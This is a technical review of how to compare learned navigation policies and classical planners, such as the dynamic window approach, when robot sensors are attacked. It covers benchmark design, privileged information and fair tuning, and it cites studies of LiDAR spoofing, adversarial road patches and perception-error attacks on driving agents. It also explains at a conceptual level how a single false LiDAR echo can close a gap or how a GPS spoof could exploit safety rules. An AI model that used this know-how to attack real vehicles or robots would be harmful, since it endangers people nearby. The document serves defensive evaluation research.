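# Comparing learned navigation policies with classical planners under sensor attack

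## Two kinds of navigation system and what a sensor attack changes

A mobile robot has to turn sensor readings into motion several times a second and reach its goal without hitting anything. Engineers build two broad kinds of system to do this. A learned policy maps readings to motion using a function fitted by training, usually a neural network. A classical planner is a hand-written algorithm that computes a path or a motion by search, sampling or optimisation over an explicit model of the obstacles. An attacker who can corrupt the sensors can make either kind fail. Anyone choosing between them for a warehouse or a pavement will want to know which fails sooner and how badly, and the answer depends a good deal on the design of the comparison.

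A planner or learned policy is one part of a navigation stack, which runs from sensors through perception and localisation (working out where the robot is) to planning and control. Planning usually has two levels. A global planner finds a route across a known map and passes on a series of waypoints. A local planner then works out the velocity that takes the robot towards the next waypoint, around any obstacles the sensors have just detected. *Hybrid Classical/RL Local Planner for Ground Robot Navigation* (Sharma, Lee and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of local planner by when the search happens. A classical planner searches the possible velocities while the robot drives, whereas a learned planner does its searching in training, so the robot only has to evaluate a network at run time.

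### From one scan to one command

A LiDAR fires laser pulses in many directions and times the echoes, so a scan is a list of distances, one for each direction.

A learned policy can turn a scan into motion in very few steps. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Local Motion Planning*, trained a network whose input is the list of distances plus one angle, the direction of a point 1 m ahead on the global path. The input passes through two layers of 512 units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function. The network then outputs a forward speed v and a turning rate ω, which the robot executes for 0.2 seconds before the next scan. There is no map, and no step checks the command against the obstacles. Obstacles affected training through the reward, which gave the network 20 points for crossing the finish line and deducted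 points whenever the nearest reading fell below 0.3 m, with larger deductions the closer the robot came.

The classical route has more stages. *ROS Navigation Tuning Guide* (Zheng, 2016) explains the version in the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source framework. The scan first goes into a costmap, a grid of the ground around the robot. The software marks the cell where a beam ends as occupied and clears the cells the beam crossed. It then inflates each obstacle, giving nearby cells a cost that decreases with distance from it. The local planner starts only after these steps.

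A common choice for that planner is the dynamic window approach. Fox, Burgard and Thrun proposed searching directly among pairs (v, ω) in *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (1996), but the standard reference is their later article, *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (1997). Holding a pair constant traces a circular arc. The method considers only the dynamic window, which is the set of pairs that the motors can reach within the next short interval. For example, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s that can change speed by 0.5 m/s each second can reach speeds between 0.4 and 0.6 m/s in the next 0.2 seconds. The planner then rejects every pair from which the robot could not brake before the nearest obstacle on the arc. At 0.5 m/s the same robot needs v²/2a = 0.25 m to stop, where a is its braking rate, so the planner rejects that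 speed on an arc with an obstacle 0.2 m along it.

The surviving arcs get a score. The objective in *Multisensor Data Fusion for Reliable Obstacle Avoidance* (2022) has the usual form:

G(v, ω) = α · heading + β · dist + γ · vel

The three terms reward pointing at the target, distance from obstacles and speed, and the highest total wins. ROS turns this round and looks for the lowest cost. With the weights that Zheng settled on for one robot, the formula is:

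cost = 32 × (metres from the end of the arc to the global path) + 20 × (metres from the end of the arc to the local goal) + 0.02 × (highest obstacle cost along the arc, from 0 to 254)

The planner samples 20 speeds and 40 turning rates, then simulates each of the 800 candidate arcs for four seconds. The robot starts along the best-scoring arc, and the planner repeats the process.

With these weights, the obstacle term can never exceed 5.08, and an extra 0.26 m of distance to the goal outweighs it. Obstacles therefore affect the robot's path mostly by ruling out arcs. *Gradient Field-Based Dynamic Window Approach for Collision Avoidance in Complex Environments* (2025) assigns an infinite cost to any arc that collides. An attacker gains much more by making a clear arc look blocked, or a blocked arc look clear, than by making an arc look slightly closer to an obstacle.

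Sometimes no arc passes the safety check. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), the robot then stays on its previous safe curve, which exists unless the robot started in an unsafe state. Ögren and Leonard (2002) can therefore call the method safe by construction in *A Provably Convergent Dynamic Window Approach to Obstacle Avoidance*, while pointing out that it sometimes never reaches the goal. Sharma and colleagues saw this failure to reach the goal on a real robot. It approached an obstacle, steered away, turned back towards it and kept oscillating, because getting round the obstacle takes three arcs in a row and the planner scores one at a time.

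This safety depends on the distances in the map being right. Sharma and colleagues found that wrong distances can cause collisions even without an attacker. When the planner brought the robot closer to an obstacle than their LiDAR's minimum range, the echoes disappeared and the robot drove into the obstacle. The search had worked correctly, but the obstacle was missing from the map. Adding a short-range sensor prevented the collisions, but the robot then got stuck oscillating. Their learned planner, SACPlanner, never took the robot close enough for the problem to arise.

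Many real systems mix the two approaches. SACPlanner is a partial mixture, since its input is an image of the costmap instead of the scan. Sharma and colleagues built a hybrid that runs SACPlanner and a dynamic-window planner side by side. The dynamic-window planner normally controls the robot, and SACPlanner takes over when the path ahead has looked blocked in three successive checks. They report a 26% improvement in navigation time over the individual planners. In Xu and colleagues' system, the dynamic-window planner always controls the robot, and a network adjusts its settings once a second. Mixing gives an attacker more targets. In the switching design, a false obstacle that lasts for three checks is enough to change which planner is in control.

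### The illustrative example

This example is invented for illustration. A robot 0.4 m wide, with a LiDAR range of 10 m, has to cross 200 cluttered scenes where the gaps between obstacles are about 0.9 m wide. It attempts each scene once with a network that maps LiDAR scans to velocities and once with a dynamic-window planner. A run succeeds if the robot reaches the far side within a time limit without touching anything.

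The planner keeps a safety margin of 0.1 m on each side, so it treats the robot as 0.6 m wide and has 0.3 m to spare in a typical gap. The network has no explicit margin, so any clearance it keeps is a by-product of its training and can only be determined by measurement.

### What counts as a sensor attack

Let o_t be the reading that the sensor would deliver at time step t without interference. Under a sensor attack, the system instead receives o_t + d_t, where d_t is the attacker's change and must lie in a permitted set B. In the illustrative example, d_t is a list of lengths, one for each beam, and B limits how long they may be and which beams the attacker may alter. Any altered reading can be written as such a sum. To hide an obstacle, for example, the attacker picks the d_t that raises the reading to what the beam would have returned if the space were empty. This changes the reading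 without moving the obstacle or the robot.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from rewards, call this arrangement a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An adversary perturbs the observation, so the policy may choose a poor action for the robot's actual situation. Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) take the term from work by Zhang and colleagues in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*.

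Worst-case performance is the performance under the most damaging attack that B allows:

W = min E[J], with the minimum over all sequences d_1, …, d_T whose every member lies in B

J is the score of a run, here 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and T is the number of time steps. E is the average over whatever the attacker does not control, such as wheel slip and ordinary sensor noise. In the illustrative example, the attacker may prepare a new sequence for every scene, so performance under attack is the minimum for each scene, averaged over the 200 scenes. If the attacker can also watch the run and react, "sequence" means a rule for choosing each d_t based on what has happened so far. Clean performance is the same average with every d_t equal to zero, and degradation is clean performance minus performance under attack.

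Nobody can compute W exactly for a realistic robot, because there are too many sequences to try. Testers instead run some attacks and report the worst result, which is an upper bound on W. This bound may be very loose if the attacks were weak.

Random noise is different from a sensor attack, though papers do not always distinguish the two. Wisniewski and colleagues put a simulated robot in a 10 m by 10 m maze. Its learned policies received 20 LiDAR distances spread over a half-circle, and the exact distance and angle to the goal. Within a square zone of the maze, 3, 5 or 7 m on a side, the simulator added Gaussian noise "ranging between 0-5 meters" to every LiDAR distance. In the camera version of the test, the image went black. The paper's table of settings lists both the noise and the black image under "attack type".

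Policies trained on clean readings with TD3 and PPO, two standard training algorithms, reached the goal in 87.2% and 83.0% of episodes without noise, but in only 51.4% and 35.2% with the 7 m zone. These results are good evidence about heavy random disturbance but weak evidence about attack, because nobody chose the noise to make the robot crash. If errors are independent and equally likely to lengthen or shorten a reading, all 20 beams will come out too short in about one scan in a million. An attacker with access to every beam can make this happen in every scan. As long as the noise stays within B, the average result under noise cannot be lower than W. The benchmark also includes no classical planner, so we cannot tell from it which kind of system copes better.

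An attacker can choose the most damaging sensor failure, while an accidental failure may be a milder one. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026) tested a trained navigation network with part or all of its vision disabled, using 500 random seeds per condition. With its LiDAR working, the network succeeded in 96.6% of runs at full vision, 91.6% with the right side of its vision off and 73.4% with the left side off. If either side is equally likely to break, the expected success rate is 82.5%. An attacker who can choose which side to disable can lower it to 73.4%.

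Physical changes to the scene are a separate category. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers in 2020 subtly altered a speed-limit sign and made Tesla cars speed up by 50 miles per hour. The camera recorded the altered sign accurately, so o_t itself had changed and d_t was zero. Usage of "sensor attack" varies. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classes such changes as physical adversarial attacks on perception and reserves "sensor attacks" for spoofing, which feeds the sensor false signals, and jamming, which drowns out the true ones. The narrower sense is better for comparing planners, because a planner that refuses to drive through a gap blocked by a real box has behaved correctly. The attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) is a sensor attack in this sense because it injects points into a LiDAR's point cloud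 where no real object exists.

Tests of any of these can be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the system's actions do not change what it senses next. For example, a tester might feed both systems the same recorded scans, corrupt some of them and measure how far the commands move. In a closed-loop test, the robot acts on each command, and the next scan comes from its new position. Suppose, in the illustrative example, that an attack adds 0.1 radians per second to the turning rate for one step of 0.2 seconds. The heading changes by about one degree. A system that corrects this at the next scan will cross the scene as before, but one that repeats the error for fifty steps will turn by nearly 60 degrees. An open-loop test of the first step would give the same result for both. Because W concerns whole runs, only closed-loop tests bear on it directly. Both Wisniewski and colleagues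 and Xu and colleagues tested in closed loop.

### Why the comparison is hard

The two systems usually take different inputs. A network like the one Xu and colleagues trained uses the current scan, whereas a dynamic-window planner uses a costmap built from many scans. In their physical tests, the parameter-setting network did better with costmaps than with raw scans. They suggest this may be because the longer history makes a costmap less sensitive to noise. Under attack, that history may limit the effect of one false echo among many true ones, but it can also keep the echo on the map until a later beam clears the cell. If a network uses only the current scan, the false echo is gone from its input 0.2 seconds later.

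The two kinds of system also perform differently without an attack. On the easiest of three physical courses, the scan-reading network of Xu and colleagues took 11.25 seconds on average, and the dynamic-window planner took 26.46 seconds. On the hardest, the network failed all three trials, while the planner completed all three. Three trials are very few, but they show that a count of failures under attack is hard to interpret without a count of failures on clean readings.

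A classical planner tends to freeze when its map shows no way through, meaning that it stops or finds no path even though a safe one exists. Zheng describes how this can happen without an attack, when the obstacles on either side of a narrow passage overlap on a coarse costmap. In the illustrative example, the planner freezes if false readings narrow a gap by more than 0.3 m on the map. To cause a collision, the readings must instead make an obstacle appear farther away than it is, by more than the 0.1 m margin.

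Learned policies can also freeze, and whether they do depends partly on training. Wisniewski and colleagues plotted 100 runs of each of two PPO policies in mazes with the 7 m noise zone. The policy trained without noise reached the goal 26 times, crashed 24 times and ran out of time in the other 50 runs. The policy trained with small noise zones reached the goal 49 times, crashed 51 times and never ran out of time. They attribute this to the reward, which penalized running out of time as much as hitting a wall, so continuing blindly was the better option. The policy trained with noise would therefore rank well ahead in a comparison that counted only successes but far behind in one that counted only collisions.

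Finally, attacking the two systems requires different methods. A network's output changes smoothly with its input, so an attacker who has its weights can calculate which small change to each distance will move the command most. This calculation is of little use against a dynamic-window planner, because a small change in the readings often has no effect until it blocks an arc and the robot suddenly turns elsewhere. The attacker has to find such changes by trial and error. A tester who uses a well-optimized attack on the network and a crude one on the planner will make the planner look more robust, even if it isn't.

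## Deciding which parts of the two systems to compare

In the illustrative example, the network works directly from a scan, while the dynamic-window planner needs other software to build its costmap first. The tester can therefore compare the network with the planner plus its costmap software, or compare the planner alone with a network that also starts from a costmap. These two comparisons can have different winners under the same LiDAR attack.

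Three designs are common. A whole-stack comparison runs two complete systems on the same robot while an attacker corrupts its sensors, so a buyer can see which system copes better. A same-perception comparison gives two planners the output of one perception system, so the tester can see which planner copes better with the same perception errors. An injection study corrupts the signal at different points in a single stack to find where corruption does the most harm and which later stages reduce its effect.

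| What to match | Whole-stack comparison | Same-perception comparison | Injection study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Same sensors in the same positions, same attack on them | Same perception output, same attack | Same scenes and sensors; only the point of attack changes |
| Prior maps | Whatever each system would have in use | Same map for both, or none | Unchanged |
| Goals | Same destination, described in equal detail | Same | Unchanged |
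| Low-level controller | Each system may keep its own | One controller for both | Unchanged, unless the test removes it on purpose |
| Update rate | Each system's own rate, on the same computer | Same rate and same delay | Unchanged |

### Whole stack against whole stack

When whole stacks are compared, the choice of sensors can decide which performs better even before any attack. *Benchmarking Classic and Learned Navigation in Complex 3D Environments* (Mishkin, Dosovitskiy and Koltun, 2019) tested both kinds of system in the same simulated indoor spaces with different sets of sensors. A well-tuned classical pipeline performed very well in cluttered spaces, but the learned systems were more robust with few sensors. In *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2019), where the task was to reach a goal position using depth images, classical agents beat learned ones on two standard benchmarks. These results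 are for clean performance, but an attack that makes a sensor useless has much the same effect as removing it. If the planner's stack has a LiDAR and a camera while the network has only a LiDAR, a LiDAR attack corrupts all of the network's sensor data but only part of the planner's.

Differences in how the two systems receive their goals are easier to overlook. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) trained a network to drive in the driving simulator CARLA and described its route by a single target point ahead. When they gave it the previous, current and next points instead, its score rose from 87.3 to 89.3 out of 100 on a benchmark of short routes. On routes of about 2 km it rose from 40.7 to 42.1, which is within the variation between training runs. They also changed how close the car must come to a point before it moves on to the next, so the extra points may not account for the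 whole gain. These gains are small, but classical planners often receive the whole route as a dense line, so a network that gets one point starts at a disadvantage unrelated to attacks.

A system's update rate affects how long it acts on a false reading. Suppose a false echo appears in one scan and scans arrive every 0.2 seconds. A system that uses every scan will act on the echo for 0.2 seconds. A system that uses every fifth scan has a one-in-five chance of picking up the echo, but will then act on it for a full second. The average exposure is the same, but one second of wrong steering is much more likely to cause a collision. In a whole-stack comparison, each system should keep its own rate, since that is the rate a buyer would get. Both should run on the same computer, because otherwise the slower one may only have had worse hardware.

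The weakness of this design is that it doesn't show which component caused the result. If the planner's stack does better, the reason could be the costmap, the planner, the motor controller or an old safety rule. That may not matter to a buyer, but a researcher can't use this design alone to show that learned policies are more fragile than classical planners.

### How privileged information spoils the result

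Privileged information is data that one system receives and the other has to estimate. *PriPG-RL* (2026) defines it for a planner that helps to train a learned policy. If s is what the policy observes, the planner's information I is privileged when s can be computed from I and I also contains task-relevant facts that s lacks. The policy can't recover I from s when two different situations produce the same s, which the paper calls state aliasing. For example, two scenes may give identical LiDAR scans even though a person is standing behind a pillar in only one of them. A planner with the true positions slows down only in the scene with the person. A network that uses only the current scan has to act the same way in both, however well it was trained.

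Nguyen and colleagues separate three forms of this advantage. The planner may know about objects that the other system's sensors can't see. It may know exact speeds and accelerations, which lets it drive safely with very small margins. It may also have a fuller description of the route. On the 2 km routes, PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner with the simulator's true state, scored 73, and their best sensor-based policy scored 62. The 11-point gap does not show that rules are better than learning. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it mostly to the limits of training by imitation, so privilege does not explain all of it. They also built a second rule-based planner that ignores road users outside the camera's view and drives more cautiously in the dark. It also scored 73, so removing part of the privilege did not lower the score on that benchmark.

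Giving a system exact data from the simulator invalidates a comparison under sensor attack. A planner that gets obstacle positions this way never uses the LiDAR, so corrupting the LiDAR can't degrade its performance. Reporting zero degradation would then reflect how the planner was connected to the simulator rather than how robust it is. Learned policies can benefit in the same way. Those that Wisniewski and colleagues tested still received the goal's exact position when noise was applied.

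Simulated traffic can also give a planner a hidden privilege. nuPlan is a driving benchmark built from recorded drives. One of its baselines, the Intelligent Driver Model, is a formula for following the car in front, and it achieved the best closed-loop scores of the baselines. But the simulated cars around it follow a similar formula, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) acknowledges that this may give the planner an unfair advantage. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that did very well on nuPlan, has a more visible advantage. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), which introduced it, states that it relies on detailed maps and on precise perception that may be unavailable in real driving.

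Running a planner on both reference and detected positions shows how much it depends on perfect input. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) describes such a test on 1,440 recorded driving states. PDM-Closed planned from the reference positions of other road users, then from the positions that a low-compute detector and a full detector would report. The source of the positions changed the planner's safety loss in 45 states. When the test left out detections that matched no real object, the number fell to 6, so phantom objects caused most of the changes. The test was open-loop with ordinary detector errors, and it doesn't measure how often the car would crash. The result suggests that a tester who only deletes objects from a planner's input will miss much of what can go wrong.

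In a whole-stack comparison, the planner should have a floor plan if the warehouse robot will have one in use. This is fair even if the network has no way to use one. An attacker who hides a wall from the LiDAR will then fail against the planner, because the wall is on the plan, and the buyer needs to know that. A same-perception comparison should not give the floor plan to only one side, because both systems must work from the same information.

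### Two planners on the same perception

*NeuroNCAP* (2024) contains an early test of this kind. UniAD, a large network that drives from camera images, produces a list of detected objects as an intermediate step in planning. The test fed that list to a very simple rule that keeps a constant speed and brakes if an object lies within two seconds' travel in a corridor extending 2 m to either side. Scores ran from 0 to 5, with partial credit for colliding at a lower speed. The rule scored 2.65 and UniAD's own planner scored 1.84, although their collision rates were almost the same, at 69.9% and 68.7% respectively. The rule nearly always stopped for a stationary car, but it crashed in every scenario with an oncoming or crossing car, although at lower speed. The rule is a useful baseline, but it is too crude to represent classical planning.

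*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) repeated the idea with complete planners. It is the best available template for a same-perception comparison, though it involves no attacks. Look kept UniAD's perception frozen and replaced only its planner. The sixteen replacements combined four ways of finding a path with four ways of working out the motion along it. Each received UniAD's detected objects with forecasts of their movement, its estimate of where the road was, the car's own speed, acceleration and turning rate, and a command to go left, right or straight. None had a detailed map. Every planner, including UniAD's, sent six waypoints, half a second apart, to the same controller.

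The tests ran in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives and can insert extra cars. Its score, from 0 to 100, multiplies the share of the route completed by an average rating for safety and comfort. Over 436 scenarios, UniAD's planner scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen classical planners scored higher and seven lower. The best scored 41.8, a gain of 9.8 points over UniAD's planner, with a standard error of 1.4. That planner finds a path with hybrid A\*, a search over positions and headings that the car can drive through, and then numerically optimizes the car's motion for the next three seconds.

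Picking the best of sixteen planners on the same scenarios used to score it favours that planner slightly, but this effect is far too small to explain the gain, and another planner with the same optimizer reached 41.0. Cautious driving doesn't explain the gain either. The classical planner started more slowly, but its advantage was smallest in the scenarios where it was much slower than UniAD's planner and largest where the two drove at similar speeds.

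Four of the sixteen used the dynamic window approach, and their scores ranged from 28.0 to 35.7 depending on the path they followed. The lowest was clearly worse than UniAD's planner and the highest clearly better. A tester who compares a network with "the dynamic window approach" therefore has to name the global planner that supplied the path, and give the network the same path if it can use one.

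UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these the best classical planner completed the route, and Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131 both planners hit a car, so the cause could be the perception, the planning or a very hard scenario. In the remaining 20 the classical planner avoided a collision but didn't finish the route. Attributing the 31 crashes to UniAD's planner needs some care, because the two systems use the same perception network but don't get the same errors from it. The two cars are soon in different places, so their cameras record different images, and a planner that slows down early may get a better view of the obstacle and so a better detection. I would not call the attribution wrong, though, because choosing where to look from is arguably part of planning.

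The classical planner's gain also depended on the scenario. It was largest with stationary and oncoming cars, at about 18 points each. There was no gain with cars that steer straight at the vehicle, where the classical planner scored 12.9 and UniAD's planner scored 13.9. UniAD doesn't predict the swerve, so both planners worked from a wrong forecast. These scenarios are the closest in the study to an attack, although no sensor was attacked and a car that aims at the vehicle is hard for any planner to avoid.

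Look lists several limits. Its results on learned perception all come from one model, and one with a stronger planner might behave differently. Look didn't run the planners on the simulator's true object positions, which would have helped to sort the 131 unexplained runs by cause. The scenarios are variants of a fixed set of scenes, so the standard errors are probably too small. The simulator doesn't penalize driving in the oncoming lane, which helps any planner that swerves around obstacles. On nuPlan, which penalizes this and supplies true objects and a map, the winning planner scored 81.6 and a simpler one scored 90.0. Planners may rank differently on noisy input than on perfect input.

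UniAD's planner uses the network's internal features, while the classical planners use the decoded list of objects. Clean tests can ignore this difference, but an attack test can't, because an altered image could delete a car from the list and leave the features largely intact, or do the opposite. The tester would then be attacking two different inputs. UniAD's planner also isn't purely learned, since a hand-written optimizer pushes its waypoints away from predicted obstacles. In *NeuroNCAP*, switching that optimizer off lowered the score from 1.84 to 0.73.

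A cleaner test would use a learned planner that takes an object list as input, then corrupt that list in the same way for both planners. The tester then has to decide which corruptions are realistic. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) shows that errors can score well on standard perception metrics and still make a planner break driving rules, so corruptions with similar scores may not be equally dangerous. In *EMPERROR* (2024), Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues trained a model to imitate the mistakes of real detectors, and the errors it generated raised the collision rate of an imitation-trained planner by up to 85%. Such errors are more believable than arbitrary edits, although a detector's natural mistakes are not necessarily the ones an attacker can cause.

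The shared controller also needs checking. *NeuroNCAP* lists its single controller as a limitation because driving models and their controllers are tightly coupled. Before any attack, the tester can measure how closely the vehicle follows each planner's waypoints. If it follows one planner's waypoints much more closely, the test results partly reflect the controller.

### One stack, attacked at different points

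*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) maps where an attack can enter a camera-driven car: in the physical scene, in the image just before it reaches the neural network, between the neural network and the controller, or along the network connection that carries the data. An injection study varies only the entry point.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Dinashi (2026) separately attacked two driving networks in CARLA. One network marks the lane in the camera image, and the other takes the image and the marked lane and outputs a steering angle. Dinashi had full access to each network's weights, limited how far any value could change, and measured how often and how soon the car failed. Attacks on the steering network caused rapid failures, but attacks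 on the lane network needed much larger changes to do similar harm. Random noise of the same size as the attacks had a negligible effect on the steering predictions.

A real camera attack would reach both networks, because both use the same image. The thesis includes this case, called "leakage", by passing the altered image on to the steering network. Without leakage, the attacker must change only one network's copy of the image, which requires access to the car's software. Testing without leakage is useful for deciding which network to strengthen, and Dinashi later made the steering network more robust by training it on attacks. But both networks are learned, so the results can't show whether learned parts are weaker than hand-written ones.

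*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies driving agents that contain both learned and classical parts. The Carnegie Mellon team took three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, from a public competition in CARLA and placed printed patterns, or patches, in the road scene. They optimized each patch using the weights of the agent's image network, but assumed that the attacker couldn't tamper with the GPS or the rest of the agent's code. This report classes such patches as physical changes to the scene, not sensor attacks, but the network's errors reach the wheels by the same path in both cases.

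In TCP and NEAT, the network predicts waypoints, and a PID controller, a standard feedback formula, turns them into steering and throttle. If the waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target, a hand-written rule makes the agent steer towards the target instead.

| Agent | Patch meant to stop the car | Patch meant to steer it wrongly | Steering patch with the rules switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
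| TCP | Car stopped | Network misled, car stayed on course | Car left its lane |
| NEAT | Car stopped | Network misled, car stayed on course | Car stayed on course |
| Rails | Car stopped | Not tested | Not tested |

The rules concern direction, which probably explains why they blocked wrong steering but not the false stops. For NEAT, Wong and colleagues think the PID controller absorbed the patch's effect on the waypoints. But when they switched off the rules and replaced the network's angle with a constant turn, the controller passed the command on and the car left its lane. They also calculate that the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

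If the team had tested only the networks, they would have counted the steering attacks as successes. This is a strong reason to measure what the vehicle does, but weaker evidence that hand-written rules make a vehicle secure. The rules worked because the GPS was accurate, and an attacker who could falsify the GPS might use the same rules to steer the car. The patches were also designed against the networks alone, and an attacker who knew the rule's threshold could try to stay just below it. The tests covered two stretches of road, and the stopping patches were tested on only one of them.

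### Corrupting the scan or the map in the illustrative example

Suppose the robot's LiDAR has one beam per degree and a 0.9 m gap lies 5 m ahead, so about ten beams pass through it. The attacker shortens the middle beam's reading to 5 m. The costmap software then marks a cell in the middle of the gap, which leaves 0.45 m on either side. The planner treats the robot as 0.6 m wide, so this one false echo closes the gap. The network receives the same false echo as one wrong distance among 360.

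When the attacker corrupts the raw scan, the next true beam through the falsely occupied cell clears it. Keeping the gap closed for five seconds means altering 25 scans in a row, and the beam to alter changes as the robot moves. If the tester instead writes the false cell into the costmap and holds it there, one edit keeps the gap closed for as long as the tester wants. The network in the example doesn't use a costmap, so the edit wouldn't affect it and it would appear perfectly robust. A meaningful map test needs a second network that takes the costmap as its input, as SACPlanner does.

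These invented results show how the two tests can disagree. Each system completes 180 of the 200 scenes without an attack.

| Attack (illustrative) | Learned policy | Dynamic-window planner |
|---|---|---|
| False echoes in the raw scan | 120 (scan-reading network) | 150 |
| False cells in the costmap | 140 (costmap-reading network) | 100 |

The top row supports the claim that the planner's stack copes better with this LiDAR attack, while the bottom row supports the claim that the planner copes worse than a network once a false obstacle is on the map. Both can be true if the costmap software clears most false echoes before they affect the planner. The tester can check this by counting how many false cells remain from one scan to the next. Neither row compares the scan-reading network with the planner on equal input, because that network never received the planner's input.

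The map test also allows corruptions that no LiDAR attacker could cause. A tester could mark the space inside the robot's outline as occupied, or erase a wall for a whole run with a single edit. If the bottom row is meant to provide evidence about LiDAR attacks, the tester should allow only maps that some sequence of altered scans could have produced.

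## Choosing and tuning the baselines

After deciding which parts to compare, the tester must choose a specific version of each. In the illustrative example, the planner could have a wide or narrow safety margin, and the network could have trained on five scenes or hundreds. Either choice can change whether the planner or the network performs better, with or without an attacker.

### Which planners and which policies

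*FlightBench* (Yu, Yu et al., 2024) compared six camera-guided systems by flying a four-rotor drone through the same simulated courses. Three of the systems were learned policies, and the other three were planners that build a map and numerically optimize a trajectory through it. The table totals each system's results over five courses, with ten flights on each.

| System | Kind | Flights completed, out of 50 | Average speed |
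|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Planner | Planner | 39 | 2.1 m/s |
| TGK-Planner | Planner | 32 | 2.0 m/s |
| EGO-Planner | Planner | 31 | 2.4 m/s |
| Agile | Learned | 35 | 3.0 m/s |
| LPA | Learned | 35 | 8.6 m/s |
| NPE | Learned | 33 | 1.9 m/s |

The learned policies completed 103 of their 150 flights and the planners 102, but which approach appears better depends on the baselines chosen. Fast-Planner completed more flights than NPE, while Agile completed more than EGO-Planner. Yu and colleagues conclude that learned methods struggle with sharp corners and blocked views. On the two courses with the sharpest turns, however, the learned policies completed 28 of 60 flights and the planners 30, and the planners would have been behind without Fast-Planner. Gaps this small may also be due to chance, which statistical tests would need to check.

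Look provides similar evidence, since some of its sixteen planners scored higher than the learned planner they replaced and others scored lower. A comparison therefore needs several planners, ideally one each that works by search, by sampling and by optimization. These families also fail differently. A dynamic-window planner may freeze, whereas a planner that improves a path in small steps can get stuck with a poor route on one side of an obstacle when there is a good one on the other.

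The learned policies need the same variety and should be current. In *FLYINGTRUST*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared three optimization-based planners with one learned policy, NavRL, on 36 simulated drones in seven kinds of scene. They warn that NavRL's weaknesses may come from its own design and training data and do not describe learned navigation in general. The comparison also sets a policy published in 2025 against planners published in 2019 and 2020. NavRL isn't purely learned either, because a hand-written safety shield adjusts its commands to avoid collisions.

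A trivial baseline shows how much of a result requires skill. In the illustrative example, this could be a robot that drives straight at its goal and stops permanently when something appears within 0.5 m. It would finish very few of the 200 scenes, but false echoes could never make it crash. If it scores best on some measure, that measure mostly rewards caution. An attack that hides obstacles would make it crash, so running it is also a quick way to check that such an attack works.

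Li and colleagues used the opposite kind of trivial baseline, a drone that flies straight to the goal and ignores obstacles. It succeeded in roughly 10 to 20% of flights in the forest and urban scenes. An attack on its obstacle sensor could not lower that figure, so it would rank first in a table that reported only degradation. On the least capable real drones, all three planners did about as badly as this baseline even without an attack, so an attack test on those drones would reveal little about planning.

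### Equal tuning effort on separate scenes

Tuning a system on the test scenes makes it look better than it would on new ones. The tester therefore needs three separate groups of scenes: one for training the policy, one for tuning both systems, and one for the final test. In the illustrative example, the tester uses the 200 scenes for the final test and generates another 100 for tuning.

Default settings can determine the result before any attack begins. Suppose the planner in the example came with a default margin of 0.25 m on each side instead of 0.1 m. It would treat the 0.4 m robot as 0.9 m wide and freeze at about half the gaps because they are narrower than that. A tester who kept the default would conclude that dynamic-window planners can't handle clutter.

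In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) show how much a real driving planner's settings can matter. They took recorded traffic and altered the movements of the other vehicles until one of them collided with the planner's car. They discarded scenes where they could find no path that would have avoided the collision. Their rule-based planner generates candidate paths along the lanes and picks the one that covers the most distance at a low estimated risk of collision. They tried combinations of its settings, such as maximum speed and acceleration, kept the combination with the fewest collisions, and tested it on scenes they had held back.

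| How they chose the settings | Collisions in regular scenes | Collisions in accident-prone scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on regular scenes | 4.6% | 68.6% |
| Tuned on regular and accident-prone scenes | 6.0% | 51.4% |
| Separate settings for accident-prone traffic, with a network to switch between them | 4.6% | 54.3% |

Retuning the planner without changing its algorithm lowered its collision rate in accident-prone scenes by 17 percentage points, though the planner then did somewhat worse in regular traffic. If researchers trained a network on dangerous scenes but tuned the planner only on ordinary ones, they would mistake an advantage of the data for an advantage of the network. Even with retuning, this planner can't change lanes, and in most scenes where a car came head-on or from behind, every combination of settings led to a collision. A planner that can change lanes would therefore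 be a better baseline.

The planner always knew exactly where the other vehicles were, so these figures don't measure resistance to sensor attack. Rempe and colleagues created the accident-prone scenes by attacking the original planner, before they retuned it. A new search against the retuned planner might have found scenes that it handles just as badly.

Undertraining the learned policy makes a comparison as unfair as leaving the planner untuned. In Yu and colleagues' simulator, data arrives about 45 milliseconds late, as it might on a real drone. They trained the learned policy LPA once with random delays of 25 to 50 milliseconds and once without any, then flew both versions on one of the hardest courses. The version trained with delays completed five of ten flights, and the other completed none. The three planners completed four, five and eight flights on the same course. If Yu and colleagues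 had left delays out of training, LPA would have done worse than all three planners instead of about as well as two of them.

Variety in training matters too. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues trained LiDAR-guided policies on 5, 10, 50, 100 or 250 obstacle courses and tested them on 50 others. The performance gap between familiar and new courses shrank as they added training courses, and levelled off at about 100. They also searched over the reward weights and found that training failed without a small reward for progress towards the goal. A policy trained on five courses with an untuned reward would be a weak baseline.

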